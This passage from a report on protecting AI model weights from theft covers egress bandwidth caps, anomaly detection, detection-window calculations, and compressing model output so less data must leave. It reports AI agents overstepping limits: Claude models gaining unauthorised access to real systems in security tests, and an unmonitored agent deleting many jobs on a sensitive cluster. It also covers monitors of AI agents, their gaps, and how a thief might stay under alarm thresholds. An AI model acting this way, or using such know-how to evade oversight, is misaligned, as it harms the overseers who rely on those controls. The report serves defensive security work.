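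Algorithmic insights, such as better training methods, are the most valuable of these small secrets and the hardest to monitor. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so stolen insights could save a rival years of work. Network monitoring cannot detect someone overhearing a conversation or reading a colleague's screen, but insights are also stored in code, documentation and collaboration tools. An engineer who opens the design documents of ten other teams in one evening stands out in the access logs, even if the documents total only a few megabytes.

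Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend dividing information into compartments and letting people see only what they need. This should also help detection, since an attempt to open files from another compartment is much more suspicious when hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to do so. For spoken leaks, colleagues may be the best detectors. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data out, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

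### RAND's monitoring requirements

RAND's security levels require the records needed for detecting anomalous access to the weights before they require the detection itself. At SL1, the company logs which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, it records every sensitive interaction, including changes to code that can read the weights, in a store that accepts new entries but no edits.

RAND introduces automated anomaly detection at SL3. Besides the jumps in throughput and other signs already mentioned, the system should look for large increases in the number of connections. It should also flag large amounts of non-text model output, because a thief may try to send weights out through the channel that normally carries the model's answers. RAND also wants the company to monitor users' questions and block distillation attempts.

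The detector must add up each user's activity across sessions, in case a thief splits the work into many small ones. It must also add up the activity of all users at a given time, in case the thief uses many fake accounts. Staff check samples of incoming and outgoing data by hand. The company frequently compares its security software with a protected reference copy to check whether anyone has altered it. RAND sets no threshold, detection rate or false-positive rate, so two companies could meet the SL3 requirement with detectors of very different quality.

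RAND's rule at SL4 is much stricter. The company must be able to identify every communication as one of "a small set of well-understood behaviors and use cases", and anything else raises an alert. Staff investigate until they understand what happened, then either add the behaviour to the permitted set or respond to it as a breach. This is closer to an allowlist, a list of everything the company permits, than to a learned score. It raises an alert for any unapproved type of connection, including one that a learned detector may miss because it closely resembles old ones.

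Learned detection is still useful for monitoring permitted traffic. Answering users is permitted, but a thief can try to hide weights in the answers, so the company has to know what normal answers look like and how many to expect. RAND concedes that comprehensive monitoring may not be feasible for all of an organisation's resources. Such monitoring is most realistic at the boundary of the protected setup, where RAND's SL4 hardware accepts only simple requests to run or train the model. RAND also wants employees with sensitive access to use devices with far fewer functions than an ordinary computer, partly because these produce less irrelevant activity for the security team to sort through.

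Intruders often delete traces of their activity, so SL4 requires hardware to make the monitoring logs impossible to edit, for example by sending them through a one-way link (a data diode) to an isolated network. A thief who controls a server cannot alter records that have already crossed the diode, but may still be able to make the server send false ones, so a separate device that counts traffic on the cable remains useful.

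RAND recommends that companies tell employees that access to the weights is monitored, as a deterrent. To make it harder for insiders to plan around a detector, it also recommends that companies at SL4 run several monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. These systems work less well against the few people who build and maintain them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they use

In 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls that combined prevention with detection. Its February 2026 risk report lists central security logs "with automated anomaly detection" among ten notable controls that protect the weights. The one-sentence entry gives no figures for how many attacks the system catches or how often it raises false alarms. Anthropic designed the whole set of controls to stop most non-state attackers, but not states that use novel chains of attacks, or insiders who have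 persistent access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, the August 2026 edition of the risk report still lists anomaly detection among its ten controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which. This keeps useful information from attackers, but outsiders cannot tell whether the detector has a known weakness.

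Anthropic has published far more about a different use of AI, in which one model reviews the actions of another. According to the February report, a Claude model checked at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, produced for more than 90 percent of employees. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Another model removed common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the remaining cases and about 20 full transcripts. In a pilot test, the reviewing model caught 91 percent of 187 synthetic examples of subtle attacks, and 98 and 100 percent in two smaller sets. Anthropic did not test the model that removes false alarms in the same way, so that model might have removed some of the attacks the reviewing model caught.

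Monitors also review too little of some traffic. According to ai.rud.is, by August Anthropic's monitors reviewed all the reasoning output from common agent tools but only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic in which models used tools. If a monitor picks each exchange independently at that rate, it has an 18 percent chance of reviewing at least one exchange in an attack spread over 100. In one incident, one of the unmonitored AI agents working on a cluster with very sensitive resources deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out from the missing jobs, but a thief who only copied files wouldn't leave such an obvious trace.

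Anthropic tightened its monitoring after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In high-risk tests, a classifier now looks for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. Anthropic also expanded monitoring to most of its other internal uses of AI agents. It had begun a broader security effort in April, before the incidents. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and it records more of what happens on individual machines so that it can see unexpected behaviour immediately. The default block is an allowlist, like RAND's SL4 rule, and doesn't depend on a learned baseline.

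In October, a more ambitious system was still a goal in Anthropic's safety roadmap. The company aims to have comprehensive central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. This would bring together evidence that separate detectors might miss, such as an unusual login followed by a small transfer.

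OpenAI also combines several measures, including egress controls, monitoring, detection and response, and insider-risk programmes, according to its statement on cyber resilience. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company is improving how it collects and monitors security logs, and describes a new system for monitoring its own AI models. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for data theft and unauthorised access, among other things. This system would probably miss someone who uses a stolen password to copy the weight file, because no AI model takes part in the theft.

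OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of first detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In that hour, an uncapped 1 Gbit/s link can carry 450 GB.

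## The case for a cap that gives detection time to work

A company that can stop a theft within an hour of its start needs a cap that delays the thief for only a little over an hour, rather than RAND's 20 years. Such a cap can be thousands of times looser, so it allows much more legitimate traffic, but the company must then rely on its alarms and the people who answer them.

### The detection window

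Let S be the effective size of the model and R the usable rate, meaning the part of the outbound rate that a thief can actually get. D is the time from the start of the theft to the alarm, and A is the time from the alarm to the moment when the data stops flowing. The company stops the theft if

S / R > D + A

The left-hand side is the detection window, which closes when enough data has left for the theft to succeed. A thief who controls the servers may be able to push all other traffic off the link, so a cautious company assumes that R equals the whole cap, C. The highest safe cap then follows:

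C < S / (D + A)

With an effective size of 100 GB, a tenth of a 1 TB file, a thief must send 8 × 10¹¹ bits. If the company needs three days (259,200 seconds) to notice and stop the theft, the cap must stay below about 3.1 Mbit/s. The table gives the limit for other response times.

| Time to notice and stop the theft | Highest safe cap | Data per day at that cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 222 Mbit/s | 2,400 GB |
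| 1 day | 9.3 Mbit/s | 100 GB |
| 3 days | 3.1 Mbit/s | 33 GB |
| 3 weeks | 0.44 Mbit/s | 4.8 GB |

A company that halves its response time can double its cap, so money spent on a faster security team also gives researchers a faster link. Overestimating the amount of data a thief needs to steal makes the cap too loose. If a thief finds a way to shrink the useful part of the model to 50 GB, the time needed to steal it under the 3.1 Mbit/s cap drops from three days to a day and a half.

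D is often much longer than A. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks when an outside tip alerted Anthropic in April 2026, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, and misuse of a key leaves different traces from a large transfer, but the incident shows that setting a cap by response time alone would be misleading. A cap of 148 Mbit/s would be enough to stop a thief from taking 100 GB within 90 minutes. If the theft also went unnoticed for three weeks before those 90 minutes, the cap would have to be 0.44 Mbit/s.

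### Fast theft and slow theft

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three speeds of theft. The fastest thefts finish before people can intervene. In the paper's example, an attacker controls 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model, that is 100 MB per server, which takes less than a second at 1 Gbit/s. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, so a response team has a chance to stop it. A slow theft takes months or years, and by then the model may no longer be worth having.

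Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, treat the cap and the detector as two steps along this scale. The cap turns a theft that would take minutes into one that takes days. Monitoring and a response team then force the thief to go even slower to avoid setting off an alarm. They note that an alarm doesn't deter a thief who can take the whole model in one operation, because the weights will be gone before anyone responds. The cap prevents such a fast theft, which gives the response team time to act.

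Suppose the company's detector notices any theft that uses more than 5 percent of the cap. A thief who wants to stay hidden can then use only a twentieth of the cap, so the theft takes 20 times as long as it would at the full cap. The times below are for an effective size of 100 GB.

| Cap | Theft at the full cap | Theft at 5 percent of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 4.4 hours |
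| 3.1 Mbit/s | 3 days | 60 days |
| 234 kbit/s | 40 days | 2.2 years |
| 12.7 kbit/s | 2 years | 40 years |

In the first row, a good detector is not enough because the link is so fast that even a thief who stays below the alarm threshold finishes in an afternoon. In the second row, the company can stop a theft at the full rate, but a thief who stays below the threshold still gets the model in two months, when it is probably still valuable. To guard against both kinds of theft, a company needs a cap well below the one that the response time alone would allow.

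The 5 percent figure is an assumption and may be optimistic. In the earlier example, a thief could add up to 160 MB an hour to a server's traffic unnoticed. If this server were the only one behind a 3.1 Mbit/s cap, 160 MB would be 12 percent of the hourly allowance, and the hidden theft would take 26 days instead of 60. Checking traffic totals over longer periods would lower the share a thief could use unnoticed. Replay verification, which reruns a sample of a model's answers on a trusted machine to check for alterations, would also lower it for weights hidden in those answers.

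### A slow theft with a fast finish

A thief can also start slowly and then speed up. Someone who stays at 5 percent of the 3.1 Mbit/s cap for 30 days can take half of the 100 GB without setting off an alarm. Taking the other half at the full rate requires a day and a half, less than the three days the company needs to respond. A cap set exactly at the limit from the inequality therefore fails if the thief has taken even a little data before speeding up.

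To allow for this, the company has to add up what a thief could take in both phases. Let q be the share of the cap that escapes notice and L the time for which the weights remain worth stealing. In the quiet phase, the thief gets at most q × C × L, and in the final dash C × (D + A). The total must stay below S, which gives

C < S / (D + A + qL)

With a three-day response, a 5 percent threshold and a model that stays valuable for two years, qL is 36.5 days and the highest safe cap is 234 kbit/s, about a thirteenth of the cap given by the simple inequality. Without a detector, the cap would have to delay the theft for the full two years and could be no higher than 12.7 kbit/s, so adding the detector allows about 18 times as much traffic.

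Interrupted thefts add up in the same way. If a company cuts off an intruder who has taken 40 GB, the next thief working for the same employer needs only 60 GB. The company must either subtract past losses from S or make the stolen part useless, which Greenblatt's regular shuffling of neurons would do. With a monthly shuffle, L would shrink to one month and the cap could rise to 2.1 Mbit/s, but only if the thief could not undo the shuffling.

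### Whether customers would notice

The analysis so far assumes that the thief can use the whole cap, but a commenter on the text compression post questioned this. The post roughly estimates that a thief taking all of a large chatbot service's outbound capacity would have the whole model in about a day, without any compression. The commenter argued that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. On this view, the link's spare capacity for busy periods and the length of time an attacker can get away with something obvious are what matter.

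R and D in the inequality depend on each other. A thief who takes more of the link finishes sooner but displaces more customers, whose complaints lead to earlier detection. Rinberg largely agreed, and didn't expect an attacker to corrupt all the traffic. The estimate is easy to adjust, since a thief who gets a tenth of a data centre's output needs ten times as long. Rinberg defended the worst case because it gives a limit that needs no such estimates. The limit is also easy to check, because the limiter should take fewer than 200 lines of code or may simply be "the width of a wire".

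The objection is strongest for a link that is always nearly full. Most links are sized for peaks and are partly idle the rest of the time. If legitimate traffic averages 2.1 Mbit/s under a 3.1 Mbit/s cap, a thief can use the spare 1 Mbit/s to take 100 GB in about nine days without causing any requests to fail. A thief can also displace traffic that nobody is waiting for, such as backups or security logs, and losing the logs would help the thief further. Rinberg expected spare capacity to leave the estimates within the same order of magnitude, but does not work at an AI company and had no internal figures.

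Failed requests are also a poor alarm because they have many innocent causes. Engineers who see a congested link will probably look for a software fault first, and may ask for a higher cap. A meter on the link is more useful because it shows that the link is at capacity day and night, whether or not customers complain. The outage does help if the company's procedure for a full link includes checking for theft before anyone adds capacity.

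### Short bursts and fixed totals

A company can reduce the spare capacity available to a thief by limiting the total data sent over a longer period instead of the speed at each moment. Rinberg suggested token-bucket limits, a common method in network equipment. The tokens here are permits to send data, not the pieces of text that a language model produces. The limiter adds permits to a bucket at a steady rate, up to a maximum. Each outgoing byte uses one permit, and when the bucket is empty, data has to wait. After a quiet night the bucket is full, so a researcher can send a large file at once instead of waiting for hours.

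If the bucket holds B bytes and fills at rate C, the most that can leave in a time t is B + C × t. The condition for stopping a theft becomes

B + C × (D + A) < S

In the example of 100 GB and three days, a 5 GB bucket lowers the steady rate from 3.1 Mbit/s to 2.9. This 5 percent reduction is well worth accepting, because a user with a full bucket can send a 5 GB file in 40 seconds on a 1 Gbit/s link, while sending it at a constant 3.1 Mbit/s would take over three and a half hours.

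A quota of 33.3 GB a day that resets at midnight is much weaker than the 3.1 Mbit/s cap, although both allow the same average rate. At 1 Gbit/s, a thief who starts at five minutes to midnight can use up one day's allowance before midnight, take the next as soon as the quota resets, and take the third 24 hours later. The thief then has all 100 GB in little more than a day, compared with three days under the cap. The company can avoid this with a token bucket, or by counting the data sent in the last 24 hours instead of the calendar day.

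### Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that combines a cap with detection. It introduced egress bandwidth controls in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its safeguards for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing whether the model needed it.

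The controls limit the flow of data out of the secure computing environments that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes many of the company's new measures as established good practice, but this one as "more unique, experimental". If suspicious traffic is blocked automatically, A may be only seconds, and D becomes the main uncertainty. Lowering the limits over time, as the company planned, would lengthen the detection window.

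To limit a link without breaking anything, engineers have to find out which programs send data through it, how much they send and why. Anthropic called the controls a "forcing function" for understanding and controlling these flows, and said the work had also helped its detection and response. This is plausible, because a transfer outside the known flows is suspicious at any size. A related measure requires employees who need access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Both measures leave the security team with fewer legitimate events to watch, which should shorten D even if the detection software does not improve.

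Any exception weakens such a system. In 2025 Anthropic was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, but it did not specify which ones.

The February 2026 risk report lists egress controls first among its notable protections and no longer calls them preliminary. In it, Anthropic describes them as "network-level restrictions" that make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, but doesn't promise the physical limit that Thiergart and colleagues want for SL5. The controls were still on the list in August, according to ai.rud.is, though one of the redacted caveats may concern them. None of these descriptions gives a rate, an effective size or a response time, so outsiders can't tell whether the controls would delay a theft long enough for defenders to detect and stop it.

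Outside data centres are a further complication, because Anthropic also offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run much of the network equipment there. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic has committed to resisting corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include teams at these three companies. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent security controls. The examples in its 2025 report include access approval, audit logs and penetration testing but not egress limits, though the list may not be complete. According to ai.rud.is, the August risk report predicts that the problem will grow as Anthropic adds computing power from providers with uneven security. It also predicts that thieves will become more interested in the weights as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse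 or imitate its models by other means.

In 2025, Anthropic called egress controls a step towards isolated networks, which it thought might eventually become necessary. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety roadmap, shows that the company's candidate projects in February included a small prototype of an isolated research environment and a set of "adaptive behavioral models" that would flag unusual activity by users and services and adjust as working habits changed. By April it had chosen the prototype and a system for verifying its AI models' answers. In May, however, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might already exist.

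By October, Anthropic had built the prototype and planned to put systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It had focused more on running workloads to test the effect on productivity than on physical security. It also added physical security goals for data centres, because it is building more of its own. Building its own data centres should make a hardware cap easier to introduce, since a company can choose the cables and meters in its own buildings.

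### Cutting the link

All these calculations assume that someone will stop the transfer. If an alarm goes off on the first day of a three-day window and nobody acts until the fourth, the cap has only postponed the loss. The company needs a person who receives the alarm at any hour, has permission to cut the link and has a way to do it that the thief can't block. If any of these is missing, A has no upper limit, and no cap satisfies the inequality for a thief who is prepared to wait.

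Permission is probably the hardest of these, because cutting the main link of a public service takes it offline for every customer. A junior engineer alone on a holiday weekend will want to be certain or reach a manager first. If the theft starts on Friday evening, a three-day window closes on Monday evening. The company should therefore decide in advance who may cut the link and on what evidence, and that nobody will be punished for acting on a false alarm. OpenAI's one-hour target for its most serious alerts is a rule of this kind. But the hour starts only at detection, so the rule doesn't limit how long a quiet theft can go unnoticed.

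The company can also make the first step less drastic by lowering the cap automatically when an alarm goes off. Suppose the alarm comes one day into a theft at 3.1 Mbit/s, with 67 GB still to go. At a tenth of the rate, the rest would take 20 days instead of two. Important customers might still get answers while the team investigates, and lowering the cap after a false alarm would be less disruptive than a complete shutdown. The order to lower the cap, like the cap itself, has to come from outside the network that the thief may control.

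Alarms can fail without anybody noticing. ai.rud.is reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's traffic from human-feedback vendors ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. According to the same post, a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI systems and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which the company has since fixed. Neither case concerned the egress controls. But if a fault or an intruder disables the detector on the outgoing link for eleven months, D is at least eleven months for any theft that begins on the first day, and a cap that relies on a three-day response offers little protection.

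A drill can reveal such a failure. Without warning the security team, the company sends a large file of random numbers out through the link and measures how long it takes someone to stop the transfer. Repeating this at different rates gives estimates of D + A and of the share of the cap that escapes notice, the two quantities hardest to work out on paper. Anthropic already hires specialists to simulate attacks on its systems, but its 2025 report gives no response times from these exercises.

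In the most extreme case, the attacker seizes the building and nobody from the company can reach the switch. Rinberg speculated that a cap might help even then, if each AI chip sat in an enclosure that destroyed the chip when opened. The attacker would have to send the weights out through the slow link, which might give a government time to retake the site. Rinberg added that this was "probably wrong in some way", because a state might get past the enclosures or read the chips through a side channel.

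## How much larger are the weights than the traffic that must leave?

A company can't set its cap below the amount of data that its users and staff need. With S again as the effective size and V as the legitimate output per day, after any compression, a thief who gets the whole allowance needs at least

days = S / V

The theft takes almost three years if the model is a thousand times larger than its daily output, but only one day if the two are equal, in which case the cap hardly helps. Outsiders can only roughly estimate the model's size and its daily output, and the time depends heavily on which model the company wants to protect and who uses it.

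### From parameters to effective size

The size of the file is the number of weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the number of bits that store each one. A trillion parameters take 2 TB at 16 bits each, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. Developers of closed models rarely publish these numbers, but a reply to Rinberg and colleagues' post on text compression collected some evidence. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. The reply's estimate for a frontier model is 1 to 10 TB, which is consistent with Anthropic's "multi-terabyte" weights.

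A thief doesn't need the whole file. Models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, as RAND points out, so a thief can round the weights and send a file a quarter the size of the 16-bit original. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. A thief who takes only some of these experts may still get dangerous capabilities, and RAND gives 25 percent of the weights as an example. Thieves will probably find other ways to send less data. RAND's tenfold discount is meant to allow for all these methods, and RAND would prefer an even larger one.

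| Model | 16-bit file | 4-bit copy | A quarter of the 4-bit copy | A tenth of the 16-bit file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 2 TB | 500 GB | 125 GB | 200 GB |
| 3 trillion (Grok 3 and 4) | 6 TB | 1.5 TB | 375 GB | 600 GB |
| 6 trillion (Grok 5 as announced) | 12 TB | 3 TB | 750 GB | 1.2 TB |

For a 16-bit file, the two specific savings multiply to 16, which already exceeds RAND's tenfold margin. That margin allows for further savings only if the developer already stores the model in 8 or 4 bits. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thieves could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of performance. Compression of 100 times would shrink the 6 TB file to 60 GB, so a company should treat RAND's factor of ten as a minimum.

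RAND doubts that 1 percent of the weights would be useful to a thief on its own, though it warns that this may change.

### How much text leaves

Rinberg and colleagues estimated that OpenAI outputs roughly 1 TB of text a day. They started from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. They counted 2 bytes per token, assumed that half the tokens were output, and guessed that OpenAI produced four times as much. However, a trillion tokens at 2 bytes each make 2 TB, not the 500 GB given in their post, so the same assumptions lead to 4 TB a day.

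However, output is probably less than half of all tokens. Most tokens are input, such as the documents and code that users send with their questions, and input doesn't have to leave. The reply that collected the model sizes put the output share at about 10 percent, based on OpenRouter's numbers. This brings the corrected estimate back down to 0.8 TB.

Two bytes per token is a reasonable figure if the company sends token numbers instead of letters. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each number takes 17 bits, or slightly more than 2 bytes, while the letters of an average English token take 4 to 5 bytes.

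The same reply also gave a higher estimate, based on Google's traffic. Google processed about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. If 10 percent of those were output, that is roughly 7 TB of text a day, or 700 GB for each of ten data centres. Google's volume had doubled in the previous two months. The reply assumed that it kept doubling every two months for eight months, which gave 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day. Rinberg largely agreed with these estimates.

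Newer figures show fast growth, but slower than that. OpenAI's programming interfaces (APIs), through which other companies' software uses its models, processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute in March 2026, according to the technology news site The Stack. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports nearly 32 billion a minute for Google's APIs in October, up 40 percent in three months. A year earlier the figure was 7 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*, so Google's traffic grew between four- and fivefold in a year.

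| API traffic | Tokens per day | Output at 10 percent | Text per day | Per site, with ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 21.6 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 4.3 TB | 430 GB |
| Google, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 4.6 trillion | 9.2 TB | 920 GB |

API figures don't include consumer apps such as ChatGPT. In early 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. That is 1,000 words each for 100 million daily users, the number Brown and colleagues assume for a service of this kind. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them received 1,000 words a day, that would add 1.6 trillion tokens, or 3.2 TB, a day. This is a high estimate for people who may visit once a week, but Brown and colleagues assume five times as many words per user.

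The two estimates for OpenAI add up to about 7.5 TB a day, or 750 GB per site across ten sites. A terabyte a day is therefore a reasonable estimate for one large site but too low for the whole company.

### The gap between traffic and cap

For a 1 TB model, RAND's SL4 example of 5 percent a year allows 50 GB of outbound data annually. A site that sends out 1 TB a day sends 365 TB a year, 7,300 times that allowance. It would use up the year's allowance in the first 72 minutes.

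The gap is smaller for a bigger model. A 6 TB file would have an allowance of 300 GB, and the same traffic would be about 1,200 times that. But if the company applies the 5 percent to the 1 TB model's effective size of 100 GB instead of its stored size, the allowance falls to 5 GB and the traffic is 73,000 times the allowance.

This strongly supports the claim, made by some of RAND's interviewees, that output limits would severely harm legitimate use, at least where the protected model serves the public. A company that wants a cap anywhere near RAND's example has to cut its output by a factor of thousands or deny most of its users access to the model.

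### A weaker model on both sides of the link

Text is easier to compress than weights, so a company can compress its answers and lower the cap, which slows the theft of the weights. Greenblatt proposed an inner data centre that holds the strong model and an outer one that deals with users. Both run a copy of the same weaker model, which is one the company can accept losing, such as an open model or an older one of its own. The strong model writes an answer, and the inner data centre sends out only the data the outer one needs to reconstruct it using the weaker model.

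The usual method is arithmetic coding, which represents a message as a range of numbers between 0 and 1. Before each word, the weak model gives every possible next word a probability, and the encoder divides the current range among them in proportion. It then keeps the part that belongs to the actual word. Suppose a user asks about the boiling point of water, and the strong model answers "Water boils at 100 degrees". With invented probabilities, the encoding could run like this:

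| Word | Probability from the weak model | Range after this word | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.00 |
| boils | 0.8 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.32 |
| at | 0.9 | 0 to 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.18 to 0.36 | 1.00 |
| degrees | 0.7 | 0.18 to 0.306 | 0.51 |

The sender needs only enough bits to identify a range inside the last one. The four bits 0011, read as a binary fraction, cover the numbers from 0.1875 to 0.25, which is narrow enough. The outer data centre runs the same weak model on the same question. The range lies in the part for "Water", then in the part for "boils", and so on, which lets the data centre recover the sentence word by word. Sending five token numbers at 17 bits each would have taken 85 bits. A real message also has to mark where it ends, which takes slightly more bits.

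If the weak model gives a word probability q, encoding that word takes −log₂ q bits. Predictable words take almost no bits, while a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. The more closely the weak model's predictions match the strong model's, the less data has to leave.

Greenblatt hoped for 0.1 bits per token. In an early experiment for his post, Fabien Roger trained small models to imitate larger ones and got below 1 bit per token. The results suggested that reaching 0.1 would take further measures, such as training the larger model to write text the small one can predict more easily. The larger models in the experiment always output their most likely next token, which makes their text easier to predict than a typical chatbot's.

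### Measured compression

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg and colleagues tested several compression methods on text from newer models and real conversations. They report compression ratios (compressed size divided by original size) and count the original at about 17 bits per token, so the ratios apply directly to traffic estimates based on 2 bytes per token.

On a large collection of chatbot conversations, an open model with 7 billion parameters achieved a ratio of 0.18. Adding adapters trained for ten topics, such as science and creative writing, lowered the ratio to 0.09. With the right adapter, it ranged from 0.05 for role-play to 0.11 for general chat. In practice, a system doesn't know in advance which adapter will fit best. Software that chose one from the user's question alone found the right topic only 55 percent of the time but still achieved 0.10, because even the wrong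 adapters had learned how chatbots tend to write.

These methods reproduce the answer exactly, which a user may not need. The strong model can instead rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compression. On competition mathematics, this lowered the ratio from 0.073 to 0.039, and to 0.034 when the researchers kept the most compressible of ten rewrites. The rewrites were about a quarter of the original length but harder to predict, so the compressed size fell only by about half. The researchers found that choosing the most compressible text had little effect on accuracy. They did not test whether the shorter text was as clear, which matters to a student who wants to understand a proof.

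The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and generates ten yes/no questions about the draft, such as whether its third step is correct. The large model, Claude Opus, answers each question with one bit, and Haiku revises the draft. The questions never cross the link, because the inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same ones. It sends ten bits instead of the thousands in a full answer, which gives ratios between 0.0006 and 0.004.

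The table applies each ratio to a site that sends out 1 TB a day and has a 1 TB model.

| Method | Ratio | Output per day | Multiple of RAND's 5 percent | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1 TB | 7,300 | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| Weak model | 0.18 | 180 GB | 1,300 | 5.6 days | 13 hours |
| Weak model with adapters | 0.09 | 90 GB | 660 | 11 days | 27 hours |
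| Rewriting | 0.034 | 34 GB | 250 | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| Yes/no questions, highest ratio | 0.004 | 4 GB | 29 | 8 months | 25 days |
| Yes/no questions, lowest ratio | 0.0006 | 0.6 GB | 4.4 | 4.6 years | 5.5 months |

No method closes the gap with RAND's example, but a company that can detect theft can manage with a less strict limit. For an effective size of 100 GB and a three-day response, the simple detection-window inequality allows 33 GB a day, almost exactly the traffic that remains after rewriting. That limit would leave no room for busy hours, though. The stricter inequality, which accounts for a slow start to the theft, allows only about 2.5 GB.

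### Why the smallest ratios are misleading

The yes/no method often fails. It produced a correct answer for 23 to 72 percent of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not on the easier benchmarks, and for 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. Haiku could make much of this improvement without Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it corrected 19 percent of its mistakes on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 23 percent when Opus answered. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, the figures were 6.5 and 7.9 percent. On competition mathematics, where the ratio was lowest, Haiku did slightly better without Opus.

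Opus also had the correct solution while answering, which it wouldn't have in real use. The researchers did not test open-ended tasks such as giving advice, where a yes/no question may have no clear answer. Some information also doesn't fit into a few yes/no answers. For example, a small model that cannot calculate the square root of 17 will not get many decimal places from ten of them.

A company could try the questions first and send the full answer, compressed with adapters, whenever they fail. The failures would then dominate the traffic. If the questions worked nine times out of ten at a ratio of 0.001, the average would be

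0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.09 ≈ 0.01

which is still about 70 times RAND's limit. At a success rate of one in two, the average would be 0.046, worse than the measured result for rewriting. The inner data centre would also have to recognise every failure, or some users would get wrong answers without knowing it.

Exact compression also has a reliability problem. Both data centres must calculate identical probabilities, but AI chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together. One small difference can put the decoder in the wrong part of the range and garble everything that follows. Rinberg and colleagues suggest restarting the code at regular intervals so that an error spoils only one block, but they consider the problem unsolved. Of these methods, compression with adapters seems the safest basis for planning,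 and it reduces traffic about elevenfold.

### Keeping reasoning inside

Like the draft SL5 Standard, Greenblatt would keep a model's intermediate reasoning inside, along with the rejected answers when the model writes several and picks the best. The company would store this text for inspection and send it out only if a monitoring system flagged it.

Suppose a model writes three tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, and the estimate of 1 TB a day includes both. Keeping the reasoning inside reduces the output to 250 GB a day, about 1,800 times RAND's limit. Using adapters as well reduces it to 22.5 GB a day, or 164 times the limit, and stealing the full terabyte of weights would take 44 days. The published token totals don't show how much of the output is reasoning, so the actual reduction could be much larger or smaller.

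AI agents complicate this. An agent that works on a customer's computer has to send out a command at nearly every step, even if its reasoning stays in the inner data centre. It may also need to refer to earlier reasoning in a later request, so the inner data centre has to store that text and retrieve it.

### Greenblatt's argument from training costs

Greenblatt argued in 2024 that the ratio should be favourable for a company's best model because of how companies divide their spending. If a model is going to process far more tokens for users than it was trained on, the company would do better to spend more on training and get a better model. He therefore expected a model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens over its lifetime as it was trained on, and perhaps fewer than it was trained on.

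Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a widely used rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. If the model processes as many tokens over its lifetime as it was trained on, and a tenth of them are output, it produces two tokens per parameter. The output and the weights would then be similar in size, and compression could make the output smaller than the weights.

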